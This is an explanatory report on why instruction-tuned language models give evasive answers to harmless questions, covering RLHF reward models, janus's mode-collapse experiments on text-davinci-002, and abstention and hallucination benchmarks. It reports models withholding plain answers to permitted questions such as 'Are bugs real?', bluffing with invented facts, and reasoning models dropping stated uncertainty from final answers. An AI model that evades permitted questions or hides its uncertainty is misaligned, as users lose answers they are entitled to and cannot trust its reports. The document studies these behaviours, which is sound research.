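# Evasive answers by instruction-tuned language models to unfamiliar questions

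## What is an evasive answer, and what makes a question unfamiliar?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers turn it into a chat assistant by training it further on example conversations and on human judgements of its replies. An evasive answer is a reply that leaves out a position the question warrants and the assistant could give.

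When asked "Are bugs real?", at least one well-known assistant model gave roughly this reply: "There is no one answer to this question." A direct answer would be "Yes, insects are real animals, with about a million named species." Ignorance cannot explain the evasive reply, because the text these models learn from describes insects at length. The question is also harmless, and nobody disputes the answer. Models without the extra training that developers add to make them helpful often give a definite reply, so the reticence seems to come from that training. General caution does not explain it either, because assistants also state invented facts with confidence.

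### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and developers adjust the model's parameters until it assigns high probability to each token of a large body of text, mostly from the web, given the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. If each word is one token, and the upright bar stands for "given", the text "bugs are real" has the probability

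$$P(\text{bugs})\times P(\text{are}\mid\text{bugs})\times P(\text{real}\mid\text{bugs are})$$

This stage produces a base model, which continues text. Nothing in its training marks a question as something to answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

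Instruction tuning uses the same objective to train the model on example requests with good answers. The examples follow a fixed format that marks who is speaking, and usually only the answer's tokens count towards the training signal. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used about 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2024, used about a million.

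Next, developers collect preference data: raters see two answers to one prompt and record which they prefer. From these records developers train a reward model, a language model refitted to output a single number $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. They fit it so that the probability of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

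The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A gap of 0 means that the rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and a gap of 2 means that the rater picks the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If raters tend to prefer cautious replies to some kind of question, more cautious replies to those questions will score higher.

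In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Unlike instruction tuning, which gives the model an answer to imitate token by token, RLHF gives it only a score for a whole answer it has produced.

The reward model is an approximation, and optimising hard against it yields text that scores well and reads badly. Lambert lists hedging and uninformative answers among the common signs of this in early chat models, and calls it an open question which errors in training cause them. To limit the damage developers subtract a cost, the KL penalty, for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned one. Anthropic's early account, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement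 Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), writes the total reward as

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{PM}}-\lambda_{\text{KL}}\,D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{policy}_0)$$

Here $r_{\text{PM}}$ is the reward model's score, policy is the model in training, and policy₀ is the model it started from. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows quickly when the model in training often produces text that the starting model would hardly ever produce. If the starting model gives a certain reply to a prompt with probability $q$, always giving that reply incurs a penalty of $\lambda_{\text{KL}}\log(1/q)$ on that prompt. The penalty is about 1.6 times $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ for $q=0.2$ and about 6.9 times for $q=0.001$. The penalty for using a stock phrase everywhere is therefore small if instruction tuning has already made that phrase common.

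Developers have since added more training stages. Lambert describes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and recipes from 2026 in which developers use several specialist models to train one final model. "Tuned model" covers all of these, from base models with only instruction tuning to models trained with the longest recipes.

How often a user sees an evasive answer also depends on the temperature $T$, a setting that controls how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The probability of picking token $i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, where $z_i$ is the model's raw score for that token. At temperature 1 the software draws tokens with the model's own probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one. Suppose a model asked "Are bugs real?" gives a 55% probability to "There", which begins a noncommittal reply, and 45%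 to "Yes", which begins a direct one. A user would get the noncommittal reply on every attempt at temperature 0, but a direct reply nearly half the time at temperature 1. Getting the same evasive answer repeatedly at temperature 0 is therefore weak evidence that the model has a strong tendency to evade.

### Kinds of non-answer

Researchers use "refusal", "abstention" and "evasion" loosely, and often for one another. The distinctions below rest on what the reply withholds and on why.

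| Kind of reply | Example | Distinguishing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | To "How do I get into my neighbour's flat unnoticed?": "I can't help with that." | The request counts as harmful or not permitted |
| Abstention | To "Where was this minor sculptor born?": "I don't know." | The knowledge is missing, or the question is not well posed |
| Request for clarification | To "What causes the symptoms?": "Which symptoms do you mean?" | An answer can follow once the user supplies a detail |
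| Hedge | To "Will this plant survive frost?": "Probably, if the frost is light." | The answer is there, with a qualification |
| Evasive answer | To "Are bugs real?": "There is no one answer to this question." | A warranted position is missing although the model could give it |

A bluff is the reverse of an abstention: a confident answer without the knowledge to support it.

Scholars of political interviews make a similar distinction. *PolERo* (2026), a study of evasion in Romanian politics, uses a scheme that Thomas and colleagues published in 2024. The scheme classes declining to answer, claiming ignorance and asking for clarification as "clear non-reply", because the speaker openly gives no answer. It classes dodging and deflection as "ambivalent" replies. The stock reply about bugs would fit either of two labels in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a system for labelling such answers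 automatically. One is "General", for information without the requested specificity, and the other is the label for declining, which also covers indirect refusals. Speakers in political interviews may have something to hide, but when applied to a language model, "evasive" describes the reply and implies no motive.

### A test for evasion, and five questions

A reply is evasive when the question warrants a position and the model could give it, but the reply does not. A question warrants a position when the evidence or the plain meaning of the words favours an answer, or when the user asks for a judgement that reasons can support. The model could give the position if it does so when the question is put in other ordinary words, or if its replies to closely related questions show the same knowledge.

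The question "Are bugs real?" is an easy case because the answer is yes whether the user means insects, software faults or hidden microphones. The ambiguity therefore doesn't justify a reply that fails to say yes.

The warranted answer to "Are ghosts real?" is that no good evidence supports their existence. Adding that many people report encounters is a hedge. "Some people believe in ghosts and others do not" is evasive because it describes opinion when the user asked about fact. The objection that belief in spirits belongs to religion, where an assistant should take no side, has some force against a flat "no" but little against a statement about the evidence.

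Whether "I don't know" is an evasive answer to "Who was Christoph Schlingensief?" depends on whether the model is able to answer. Schlingensief was a German film and theatre director who is well documented but not widely known. "I don't know" is a correct abstention from a small model whose parameters hold nothing about him. The same reply is evasive if the model names his films when the user words the question differently. An observer therefore can't classify the reply from its text alone and has to measure the model's knowledge separately.

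The question "What is your favourite colour?" assumes that the model has preferences. The reply "I don't have one, since I don't see colours" is not evasive, because it takes a position on that assumption. A playful "Green" is not evasive either. A paragraph on how tastes differ between people is evasive, because the user did not ask about people.

The test fails for moral dilemmas. For example, philosophers have argued for decades about whether someone should divert a runaway tram that will kill five people onto a track where it will kill one, and they still disagree. A reply can legitimately give a reasoned verdict or explain why philosophers disagree. A reply that says only "It depends on your values" looks evasive, but people will disagree about how much more the question warrants if they hold different views about what an assistant is for. Other moral questions warrant a direct answer,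 such as "yes" to "Is it wrong to torture animals for fun?"

### How published taxonomies divide the ground

*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. It treats abstention as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm, so its definition is broader than the one in the table above. Three quantities between 0 and 1 determine when a system should abstain: how answerable the query is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the query and response align with human values. The system abstains fully if any of them is 0 and answers if all are 1. In all other cases, the designer chooses a rule.

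The first two quantities correspond closely to warrant and ability. "Are bugs real?" scores high on all three, so a noncommittal reply to it is what Wen and colleagues call over-abstention, and it would count toward one of the measures they collect, the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains. Their framework differs from the test here in two ways. They list "multiple perspectives without expressing preference" as a form of abstention but exclude ignoring or reframing a question, which they count as a failure to follow instructions. A reply that changed the subject to the life cycle of beetles would therefore be evasive by the test here but would not be abstention in the survey. They also hold that a system should abstain when a user asks for its personal opinions or values, which would make abstention the right response to the favourite-colour question.

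The contextual noncompliance taxonomy from *The Art of Saying No* is less closely related to evasion. In Ai2's summary of that work, *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), the requests a model should not simply comply with include unsafe, incomplete, unsupported, indeterminate and "humanizing" ones. A noncompliant reply need not withhold anything and can take a clear position. For example, a model asked when George Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer* is noncompliant in Ai2's terms if it replies that he did not write it.

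The sharpest disagreement with Ai2 is over indeterminate requests, which have no single correct response. For subjective questions, Ai2 counts a summary of several views as proper noncompliance. When asked for the most iconic moment in aviation history, GPT-4 named the Wright brothers' 1903 flight, and Ai2 scored this as compliance, the undesired outcome. By the test used here, GPT-4 did well because the user asked for a choice and a defensible one exists. Ai2 worries that direct answers to questions such as "What's the best country?" spread a bias, which is a fair concern for a system with millions of users. The concern is much weaker for aviation, where a reader who dislikes the choice can name another and nobody is worse off. A high noncompliance score on Ai2's dataset, CoCoNot, may therefore include evasive replies, so comparing models on it does not measure evasion.

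In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) base a three-layer taxonomy on pragmatics, the study of how people use language to act on one another. The first layer, action, records whether the response carries out the request fully, partly or not at all, based on what it does even when its wording states something else. The second layer applies to non-compliant responses and records the stated reason: a lack of capacity, the system's rules, the wrongness of the request, or no reason. The third layer records whether the wording is explicit or implicit, along with additions such as apologies and hedges. Two coders agreed perfectly on actions and reasons in a sample of 100 responses.

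"I have no favourite colour because I am an AI" fits the capacity label well, but "There is no one answer to this question" fits none of the reasons, because it attributes the difficulty to the question itself. Li and colleagues did not need a category for such answers, since all 200 of their prompts were harmful. In their sample of 100, coders found 77 non-compliant responses, none of them hedges. Recent models, at least, refuse harmful requests bluntly, and a classifier built to detect those refusals could easily miss a noncommittal reply to a harmless question.

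### Three ways for a question to be unfamiliar

People who study odd replies often say that the model met an unfamiliar question, and the phrase can mean three different things.

A question may be unfamiliar because it asks for something the model did not learn in pretraining. *Prudent Silence or Foolish Babble?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pairs 2,078 questions about invented names, such as "What is the capital city of Eprurg?", with 2,072 questions that use the same templates and real names. The Eprurg question is unfamiliar only in the knowledge it requires. No model can have learned the answer, but the wording is ordinary apart from the name, and raters will have compared many similar sentences naming a capital.

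A question may instead be unlike the prompts used in tuning. "Are bugs real?" is probably one such question, because people who write example requests have little reason to ask whether insects exist. According to Lambert, instruction tuning trains the model to predict the next token when the preceding text is close to examples it has seen. When a question is far from those examples, the model's behaviour depends on what carries over from tuning. One hypothesis is that the model learns a fallback answer, a stock response it also gives to unfamiliar questions when it cannot use their content.

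Finally, the answers may be unlike those the reward model was trained on, which depends on the question and answer together. "How can I improve my sleep quality?" is a common request on a well-covered subject. But if raters had only ever compared long, friendly lists of tips, a curt one-sentence reply would be unlike the reward model's training data, and its score would be little better than a guess. Lambert mentions an extreme case, in which models learned to repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gave them high scores. The KL penalty helps limit this problem by keeping answers close to those of the reference model.

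Experimenters can separate the effects of knowledge and wording by changing one and holding the other fixed. Liu and colleagues replaced a single noun in real search questions, so that "What is the orange stuff on my sushi?" became a question about "my Wazzasoft". If the reply changes, missing knowledge is the likely cause, because the form is the same. Experimenters can also keep the topic and change the wording, for instance by rewriting "Are bugs real?" as the quiz item "True or false: insects exist." A model that answers "true" to the quiz item but "there is no one answer" to the original question has the knowledge, so its second reply is evasive.

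## What did a tuned model say when asked whether bugs are real?

The model text-davinci-002, which OpenAI offered to software developers in 2022, replied "There is no one answer to this question" when asked whether bugs are real. The question came from a researcher who writes as janus and who then worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which janus posted that November, describes the result. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety share informal research. For comparison, janus asked the same question of davinci, the original GPT-3, which is a base model.

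### Near-identical replies

Even at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 gave very similar replies each time, all saying that the question has no single answer, whereas the replies from davinci varied.

The replies were so similar because text-davinci-002 gave most tokens a very high probability, often above 99%. These probabilities multiply over a whole reply, so a model that gives each of 30 tokens a probability of 99% will produce that exact wording about 74% of the time, compared with about 4% at 90% per token.

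For a similar prompt, janus drew the possible replies as branching blocks, with height showing probability. The blocks for davinci shrank quickly as its probability spread over many continuations. A few of text-davinci-002's branches stayed tall far into the reply. After one line break, the model had a better than even chance of producing another line break and then "There is no".

The model answered "Are AIs real?" with almost exactly the same template, and readers of the post tried other nouns. One found that "Are birds real?" could produce a reply in the same format. Another found that "Are people real?" had only about a 20% chance of getting an answer that started with "Yes", and much of the remaining probability went to hedged answers, while bananas, mammals and cows got a plain yes. Since these questions share the same form and the model had certainly learned that people exist, neither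 the wording "Are ... real?" nor missing knowledge is enough to explain which nouns trigger the stock reply.

The term janus used for the phenomenon, mode collapse, comes from research on image generators that end up producing only a few kinds of picture. In language models it means a strong bias towards particular outputs, and the reference page *Generative AI mode collapse* applies it to the loss of diversity after RLHF or instruction tuning. Collapse and evasion are separate properties. A model that replied "Yes, insects are real" every time it was asked whether bugs are real would have collapsed completely, but it would be a good assistant. A model could also evade the question in many different wordings without having collapsed.

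The post also discusses a case in which Riley Goodside, known for his experiments with prompts, asked "GPT-3" what the letters of the alphabet look like. The replies were badly wrong and kept recombining rectangles with straight and curved lines. janus guessed from the style that the model was text-davinci-002, and got fairly accurate descriptions by first showing it examples that described each letter in a different way. The replies Goodside received were stock answers too, but unlike the noncommittal reply about bugs, they made definite claims that were false.

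### Raising the temperature

Several people suggested to janus that tuning had simply lowered the model's effective temperature. This can be tested. If tuning acted like cooling the base model to a temperature $T_0$, each token's new probability would be proportional to the old one raised to the power $1/T_0$. Sampling the tuned model at temperature $T$ would then give

$$p_{\text{tuned}}^{\,1/T}\;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}^{\,1/(T_0T)}$$

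Setting $T=1/T_0$ makes the exponent 1, which restores the base model's probabilities. If tuning had worked like a temperature of 0.7, for example, sampling at about 1.4 would restore the variety.

At a temperature of 1.4, janus saw little change. At 1.9, the replies soon broke down into word salad, but until the first nonsensical token they stayed close to the claim that there is no universal answer. The replies did not become normally varied at either temperature.

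An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model gives its most likely token a probability of 99.99% and spreads the remaining 0.01% evenly over 1,000 others, most of them unsuitable. At temperature 1.4, the most likely token still has a probability of about 99%, and the chance of picking such a token 20 times in a row is about 82%. At 1.9, the token's probability falls to 83%, and the chance of 20 in a row falls to about 2%. The tokens picked instead are usually nonsense, because the higher temperature raises the probability of all 1,000 alternatives equally and only a few of them make sense.

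Janus concluded from these results that the gap in probability between the most likely token and the rest was larger than lowering the base model's temperature could produce. Most of the next most likely tokens were still reasonable words, but their probabilities had shrunk almost to zero. The test covers only one question and a small number of samples. It is enough to reject a uniform drop in temperature as the explanation for this reply, but it doesn't show what tuning did instead.

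### Editing the answer midway

In one follow-up test, run at temperature 0, text-davinci-002 answered a variant of the bug question with a short paragraph that weighed two sides and left it "up to the individual to decide whether or not they believe bugs are real". Janus then changed some words in the middle, deleted everything after them, and let the model continue from there.

A small edit replaced "there" in the first sentence with a mention of bugs. The model adjusted its grammar to fit and ended almost the same way, writing that "whether or not bugs are real is up to each individual to decide". A larger edit inserted the claim that people who think bugs are real "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", but the final sentence was still identical to the original. It took several more attempts to find an edit that led the model to write that bugs are probably real.

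To describe endings of this kind, janus borrowed the word "attractor" from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where it means a state that a system returns to after a disturbance. The model's text stayed consistent with the edits for as long as it needed to make sense, then went back to the template. The model assigned high probabilities to its tokens throughout, even in the reply that did not return to the template. In davinci, janus found no such attractors, even at low temperature.

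One reader pointed out that the second sentence of these replies always contrasted with the first, and that neither affected the last. The reader was objecting to describing the model as planning, but the observation also exposes a flaw in the reply as an answer. The ending stayed the same when janus made one of the two opposing views absurd, so the reply only looked like balanced reasoning. Someone reading it would take "it is up to the individual" for a conclusion drawn from those views. The evidence is a handful of edits to a single answer, each run once because a repeat at temperature 0 gives the same text. It shows that the ending was robust on this prompt, but not how common such endings were.

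### How often the model evaded

In the comments under the post, a reader gave the model only the question "Are bugs real?" and checked how likely each opening was. The model began with a blank line 99.9% of the time, and the probabilities for the first word after it were as follows.

| Opening | Probability | Usual continuation |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 38.46% | "Yes, bugs are real" |
| "There" | 35.53% | No simple answer, then a yes for each meaning of the word |
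| "B" | 12% | "Bugs are real" |
| Anything else | About 14% | Not given |

By this count, the model gave a direct answer about half the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0, where it would always begin with "Yes". The reader said it was misleading to suggest that the model always denied there was a definite answer, but that this was not critical to the post's argument. A second reader repeated the test and got the same figure for "There", 36%. That reader had expected something closer to 90% after reading the post, but still thought 36% was very high for such a silly answer to a question that janus had probably picked for its odd result.

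The 36% is compatible with token probabilities above 99%, because those measure how predictable the rest of the reply is once it has begun. If "There" has a probability of 35.53% and each of the next 30 tokens has a probability of 99%, that exact reply will appear about 26% of the time.

The 36% is harder to reconcile with the near-identical replies that janus saw at temperature 1. At that rate, even five independent samples would all begin with "There" less than 1% of the time. The two prompts probably differed slightly. In the reader's test the model produced the blank line as a single token, but on the prompt janus plotted it produced two separate line breaks, and small differences in layout can change an opening's probability considerably. The evasive opening was common, but its frequency depended on details that a user would hardly notice.

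The reader said that their "There" replies typically ran "If you mean X, then the answer is yes", followed by the same for Y. A reply like that hedges but still answers yes, whereas one that leaves the existence of bugs to the individual is evasive. The 35.53% covers every reply that began with "There", and neither reader counted how many of them withheld the answer, so the rate of evasion on the bare question could have been well under a third.

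The same reader also tried asking for directness. Asking the model to answer frankly raised the share of straightforward answers only from about 50% to 55%, but asking it to answer "clearly and concisely" raised the share to more than 95%. The model therefore had the knowledge to answer, and a small change in wording was enough to get it. Its replies that left the matter to the individual were evasive answers rather than abstentions.

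### Corrections about the training

janus originally titled the post "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF" and blamed RLHF throughout. Less than two weeks later, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. The mistake was widespread. For months janus had discussed the odd behaviour with dozens of people as an effect of RLHF, and nobody had objected. OpenAI's documentation called text-davinci-002 an InstructGPT model, and the InstructGPT paper described RLHF. Only a side note in an OpenAI blog post mentioned that the models on offer were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method.

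OpenAI soon published a description of the method, which it called FeedME. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. FeedME was therefore instruction tuning without RLHF.

The correction does not rule out RLHF as an indirect source of the stock reply. When asked which models had written the top-rated answers, Jan Leike of OpenAI replied that they were "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models. A commenter on the correction pointed out that if some of those earlier models had been through RLHF and had already acquired the stock reply, text-davinci-002 could have copied it from them. Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained the earlier models, so this possibility remained unconfirmed.

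After the correction, janus still held that RLHF can produce collapse too, and cited an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. His colleagues had accidentally trained a model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment, and every story it continued ended up at a wedding party. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can create an attractor, but the case was extreme and involved no questions.

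The comparison may also have used the wrong base model. In a footnote to the original post, janus said that text-davinci-002 had probably started from code-davinci-002, a later base model, rather than davinci. Commenters on a 2023 follow-up post said the same. Any difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 could therefore come from the extra pretraining as well as from the tuning. For random numbers, janus found that the two base models behaved alike, which makes pretraining a less likely explanation. For the bug question, davinci was the only base model whose replies janus showed, so that comparison suggests an effect of tuning but doesn't rule out an effect of pretraining.

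### The attempt to reproduce the results

In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture published *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, which repeated several of the original post's tests on text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI did train with RLHF. Most of their work concerned random numbers. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 had strongly favoured 97, while davinci had spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Janus had found that text-davinci-002 gave its most likely number a probability of about 10% to 70%, depending on the prompt.

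The Conjecture researchers measured the spread as entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possible next token. A model that gives all 101 numbers equal probability has an entropy of about 6.7 bits. If it gives the number 97 a probability of 70% and divides the rest evenly among the others, the entropy falls to about 2.9 bits.

On the prompt that had produced 97, text-davinci-003 showed no such spike. On a prompt asking for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy of the three. The researchers later called this result weaker than they had hoped, because text-davinci-002 didn't seem to answer with a number. Across four prompts, they found no consistent tendency for the base model to have higher entropy. But two of the four were transcripts of a computer printing a random number, and janus had already reported that text-davinci-002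 gave a fairly flat spread when the prompt imitated a Python session. The lack of collapse on such prompts is therefore weak evidence about prompts that look like a conversation. The researchers accepted that OpenAI's tuning of text-davinci-002 did seem to cause collapse on the two prompts taken from the original post.

The Conjecture researchers also tested a story from the original post. In that post, janus had asked text-davinci-002 to continue a tale in the clipped style of the 4chan forum, told by a lawyer acting for LaMDA, the Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine had claimed was sentient. The lawyer repeatedly left almost as soon as the story had started. This impressed janus more than the answers about bugs, because such stories must be rare in tuning data. But when the researchers gave the untuned davinci a prefix of the story at temperature 0.3, the lawyer left in six of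 ten continuations, and most of the others fell into repetition. A low temperature favours likely endings in any model, so the two experiments are not strictly comparable. Even so, the early exit is no longer a clear effect of tuning.

A commenter on the follow-up post objected to the entropy measure. In the commenter's experience, text-davinci-003 wrote a much narrower range of poetry than text-davinci-002 and kept rhyming after users told it to stop. Next-token entropy could miss this entirely. The commenter compared the problem to a grandmaster playing a weak opponent, who may have many good moves at every turn, all leading to victory. The model that ended its stories in wedding parties might likewise have looked varied from one token to the next. The commenter proposed comparing the meanings of whole replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together.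 One of the post's authors answered that they had tried this and given up because the method placed plainly similar replies far apart.

The objection also applies to evasive answers. "There is no one answer", "It depends on what you believe" and "People disagree about this" begin with different tokens, so a model that chose evenly among them would have fairly high entropy at the first word even though every answer was evasive. Low entropy is not a sign of evasion either, since a model that always answers yes has low entropy too. Even a perfect measurement of entropy would not have answered the original question, and the Conjecture researchers did not report asking text-davinci-003 whether bugs are real. Another commenter noted that OpenAI was removing access to code-davinci-002, the base model that would have been the right comparison.

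### An odd question in an ordinary format

The bug question was odd in content but familiar in format, since people writing examples for instruction tuning often write short questions that expect an answer. One reader of the original post suggested that the model replied as it did partly because the word "bugs" was so improbable in that position.

In janus's tests, formats of this kind were the most likely to cause collapse. Question-and-answer layouts and instructions of any sort tended to cause it, as did prompts that let the model repeat an earlier passage almost verbatim. Formats less like a chat often prevented it. The imitation Python session gave well-spread numbers, but the spread was much poorer when janus placed the same code inside a conversation. A few examples that differed strongly from one another could also restore variety, as they did for the shapes of letters.

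This pattern is evidence against the simplest version of the fallback idea, in which a stock reply becomes more likely the further a prompt lies from the tuning data. The Python session was further away than the bug question, and it did better. The main evidence for collapse on a truly distant prompt was the lawyer's early exit, but davinci reproduced it. The observations better fit a narrower version, in which the familiar format triggers the assistant's usual manner of answering, and the odd content does little to determine which of its learned answers the model gives. But janus gathered these patterns informally, across prompts that differed in many ways at once, and noted that they did not predict every case. To separate the effects of format and content, an experimenter would have to ask about the same odd subjects both in a chat and outside one, and count how often the response contains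 no answer.

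## Are tuned models more evasive than their base models?

Whether tuned models are more evasive depends on the kind of question. On factual questions, they withhold answers less often than base models and give wrong answers more often. Tuning also makes models better at recognising several kinds of unanswerable question and more likely to refuse harmful requests. In moral dilemmas, it seems to make them more likely to answer "no" and to favour inaction.

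The experiments behind these findings counted abstentions, refusals and errors, but not noncommittal replies to simple, harmless questions like the one about bugs. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about evasive answers.

### Factual questions

When they can't answer a factual question, tuned models are less likely than their base models to avoid it and more likely to give a plausible but wrong answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported this in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), after sorting answers from OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA models and the BLOOM models into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

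People tend to decline problems that are beyond them, but the models did not avoid hard questions more than easy ones, according to *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release from Universitat Politècnica de València, where several of the researchers work. On hard tasks, readers often accepted incorrect results as correct, even when they could say they weren't sure.

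Whether less avoidance after tuning means less evasion depends on what the base models did instead of answering. Base models don't reliably say "I don't know". Given a sum it can't do, a base model may write another sum, repeat the question or change the subject. If tuning removes such replies, the model has become better at staying on task, but not necessarily more willing to take a position.

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when they run out of knowledge. Their main test used 95 questions, each with a short list of well-known answers, and the prompts asked for more items than exist. One prompt read "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", followed by the number 1 for the model to continue from. The rings have five colours, so a model that keeps going after the fifth must either repeat itself or make something up.

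The researchers call these responses fallback behaviours and distinguish three kinds. A model may repeat earlier text word for word. It may produce degenerate text, which repeats a pattern with small variations. Or it may hallucinate, which in this test means adding a new item that is false.

In one comparison at temperature 0, tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo and Pythia models repeated themselves less and hallucinated more, on average, than their base models. The difference was much larger for Llama and OLMo than for Dolly, a version of Pythia that had less tuning than the others.

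Larger models showed a similar shift. Some prompts asked about people who do not exist, such as a manga artist named Haru Tanemura. Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters fabricated about 15% of their answers to these prompts, and larger ones fabricated over 30%. None of the models abstained.

The tuned version of Llama 3 70B was an exception. It gave fewer items of every kind, including correct ones, because it often stopped early or changed the subject. When listing the colours of the Olympic rings, for example, a model is right to stop after the fifth, but stopping after the third omits two that a model of this size could almost certainly give. Hallucinations made up a slightly larger share of the tuned version's items than of the base version's.

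The test may exaggerate the effect of tuning, because tuned models have learned to follow instructions and are prompted for 25 items. When Ivgi and colleagues left out the number, larger Pythia models still repeated less and hallucinated more than smaller ones, with average hallucinations rising from 2.9 to 6.2. The effect of size therefore doesn't depend on specifying a number, but the effect of tuning still might, because Pythia models are base models.

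Nearly all the tuned models hallucinated more when told to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more. The base models were instead given three example lists that each ended with a change of topic. Base Llama 2 and Llama 3 often copied this way of stopping, while Pythia and OLMo rarely did. Because the tuned models got an instruction and the base models got examples, the results don't show which group is better at stopping.

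This experiment could hardly have detected evasion, because its prompt asked for a numbered list, which discourages replies like "There is no one answer to this question". It does show that most tuned models are more likely to bluff when they lack the relevant knowledge.

Tuning can also make a model's probabilities a poorer guide to whether its answers are correct. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Ivgi and colleagues cite OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 as suggesting that tuning worsens calibration and leads to hallucinations to which the model assigns high probability. Suppose a developer makes a model abstain whenever its confidence is below 60%. A calibrated model would abstain on questions it gets right only half the time, but a model that gives those answers a probability of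 90% will answer all of them.

### Questions without a definite answer

Some questions should not get a definite answer from any model. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta's FAIR laboratory, 2025) tests whether models recognise these questions. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. It divides the questions into the six kinds below, shown here with illustrative examples. The last column applies this report's test for evasion, which is not part of the benchmark.

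| Kind of question | Example | Is a reply that takes no position evasive? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | "How many inhabited planets are there?" | No, if it says that nobody knows |
| False premise | "Why do goldfish lay their eggs in trees?" | Yes, because the model could correct the premise |
| Stale | "Who won last week's election?" | No, if the election came after the model's training data |
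| Subjective | "Which is the better film, *Alien* or *Aliens*?" | Often, because the user asked for a choice |
| Underspecified context | "How many apples are left?", with no story before it | No |
| Underspecified intent | "How old is Jordan?" | No, if it asks which Jordan the user means |

In Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark, caveats, expressions of uncertainty and partial answers can count as abstention, as well as a plain "I don't know". A rise in abstention on the benchmark may therefore include more hedges and evasive answers. A language model judged each reply, and its verdicts were 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

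Their main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. They also report precision, the share of the model's abstentions that were appropriate:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{unanswerable questions}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{all abstentions}}$$

Precision was generally high, which is some evidence against widespread over-abstention, but the strength of that evidence depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model abstains on 600 of 1,000 unanswerable questions with a precision of 95%. It must also have abstained on about 32 answerable questions. That is about 3% of the answerable questions if there were 1,000 of them, but nearly a third if there were only 100.

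To see what each stage of training contributes, the researchers compared the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the versions of Tülu 3 that Ai2 saved during training. Tülu 3 first went through instruction tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

On most kinds of question, recall tended to improve during instruction tuning and DPO, and so did accuracy on answerable questions. The main exception was questions with underspecified context, where recall fell sharply during instruction tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example requests contained few such questions. That is plausible, since someone writing example requests with good answers has little reason to include a maths problem with missing figures.

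Recall then fell during the final stage. This kind of reward gives a model credit for a correct final answer, so it may teach the model to always give an answer. The researchers saw consistent results with the 70B model, so the effect is less likely to be specific to the smaller model.

The improvement during the first two stages shows that tuning can teach models to abstain when it is useful. But a higher score can also mean more evasion. Ai2's CoCoNot benchmark, for example, counts abstaining on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions as correct.

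The effect of the training method also depends on what researchers measure. Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF generalised better to new inputs than supervised tuning did, but produced less varied output. A model can therefore answer unfamiliar requests well on average and still give nearly the same reply each time it receives the same request.

The fall in abstention during Tülu 3's final stage led Kirichenko and colleagues to test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They compared two reasoning models with the tuned models each was built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and the other was s1.1, made from Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average, including in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy.

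Some of the mathematics questions were ordinary problems with everything before the final question deleted. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. Their intermediate steps frequently mentioned uncertainty that their final answers left out.

Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed about the same or got worse, depending on the dataset. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 had mixed results. A system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) that described when to abstain increased abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models.

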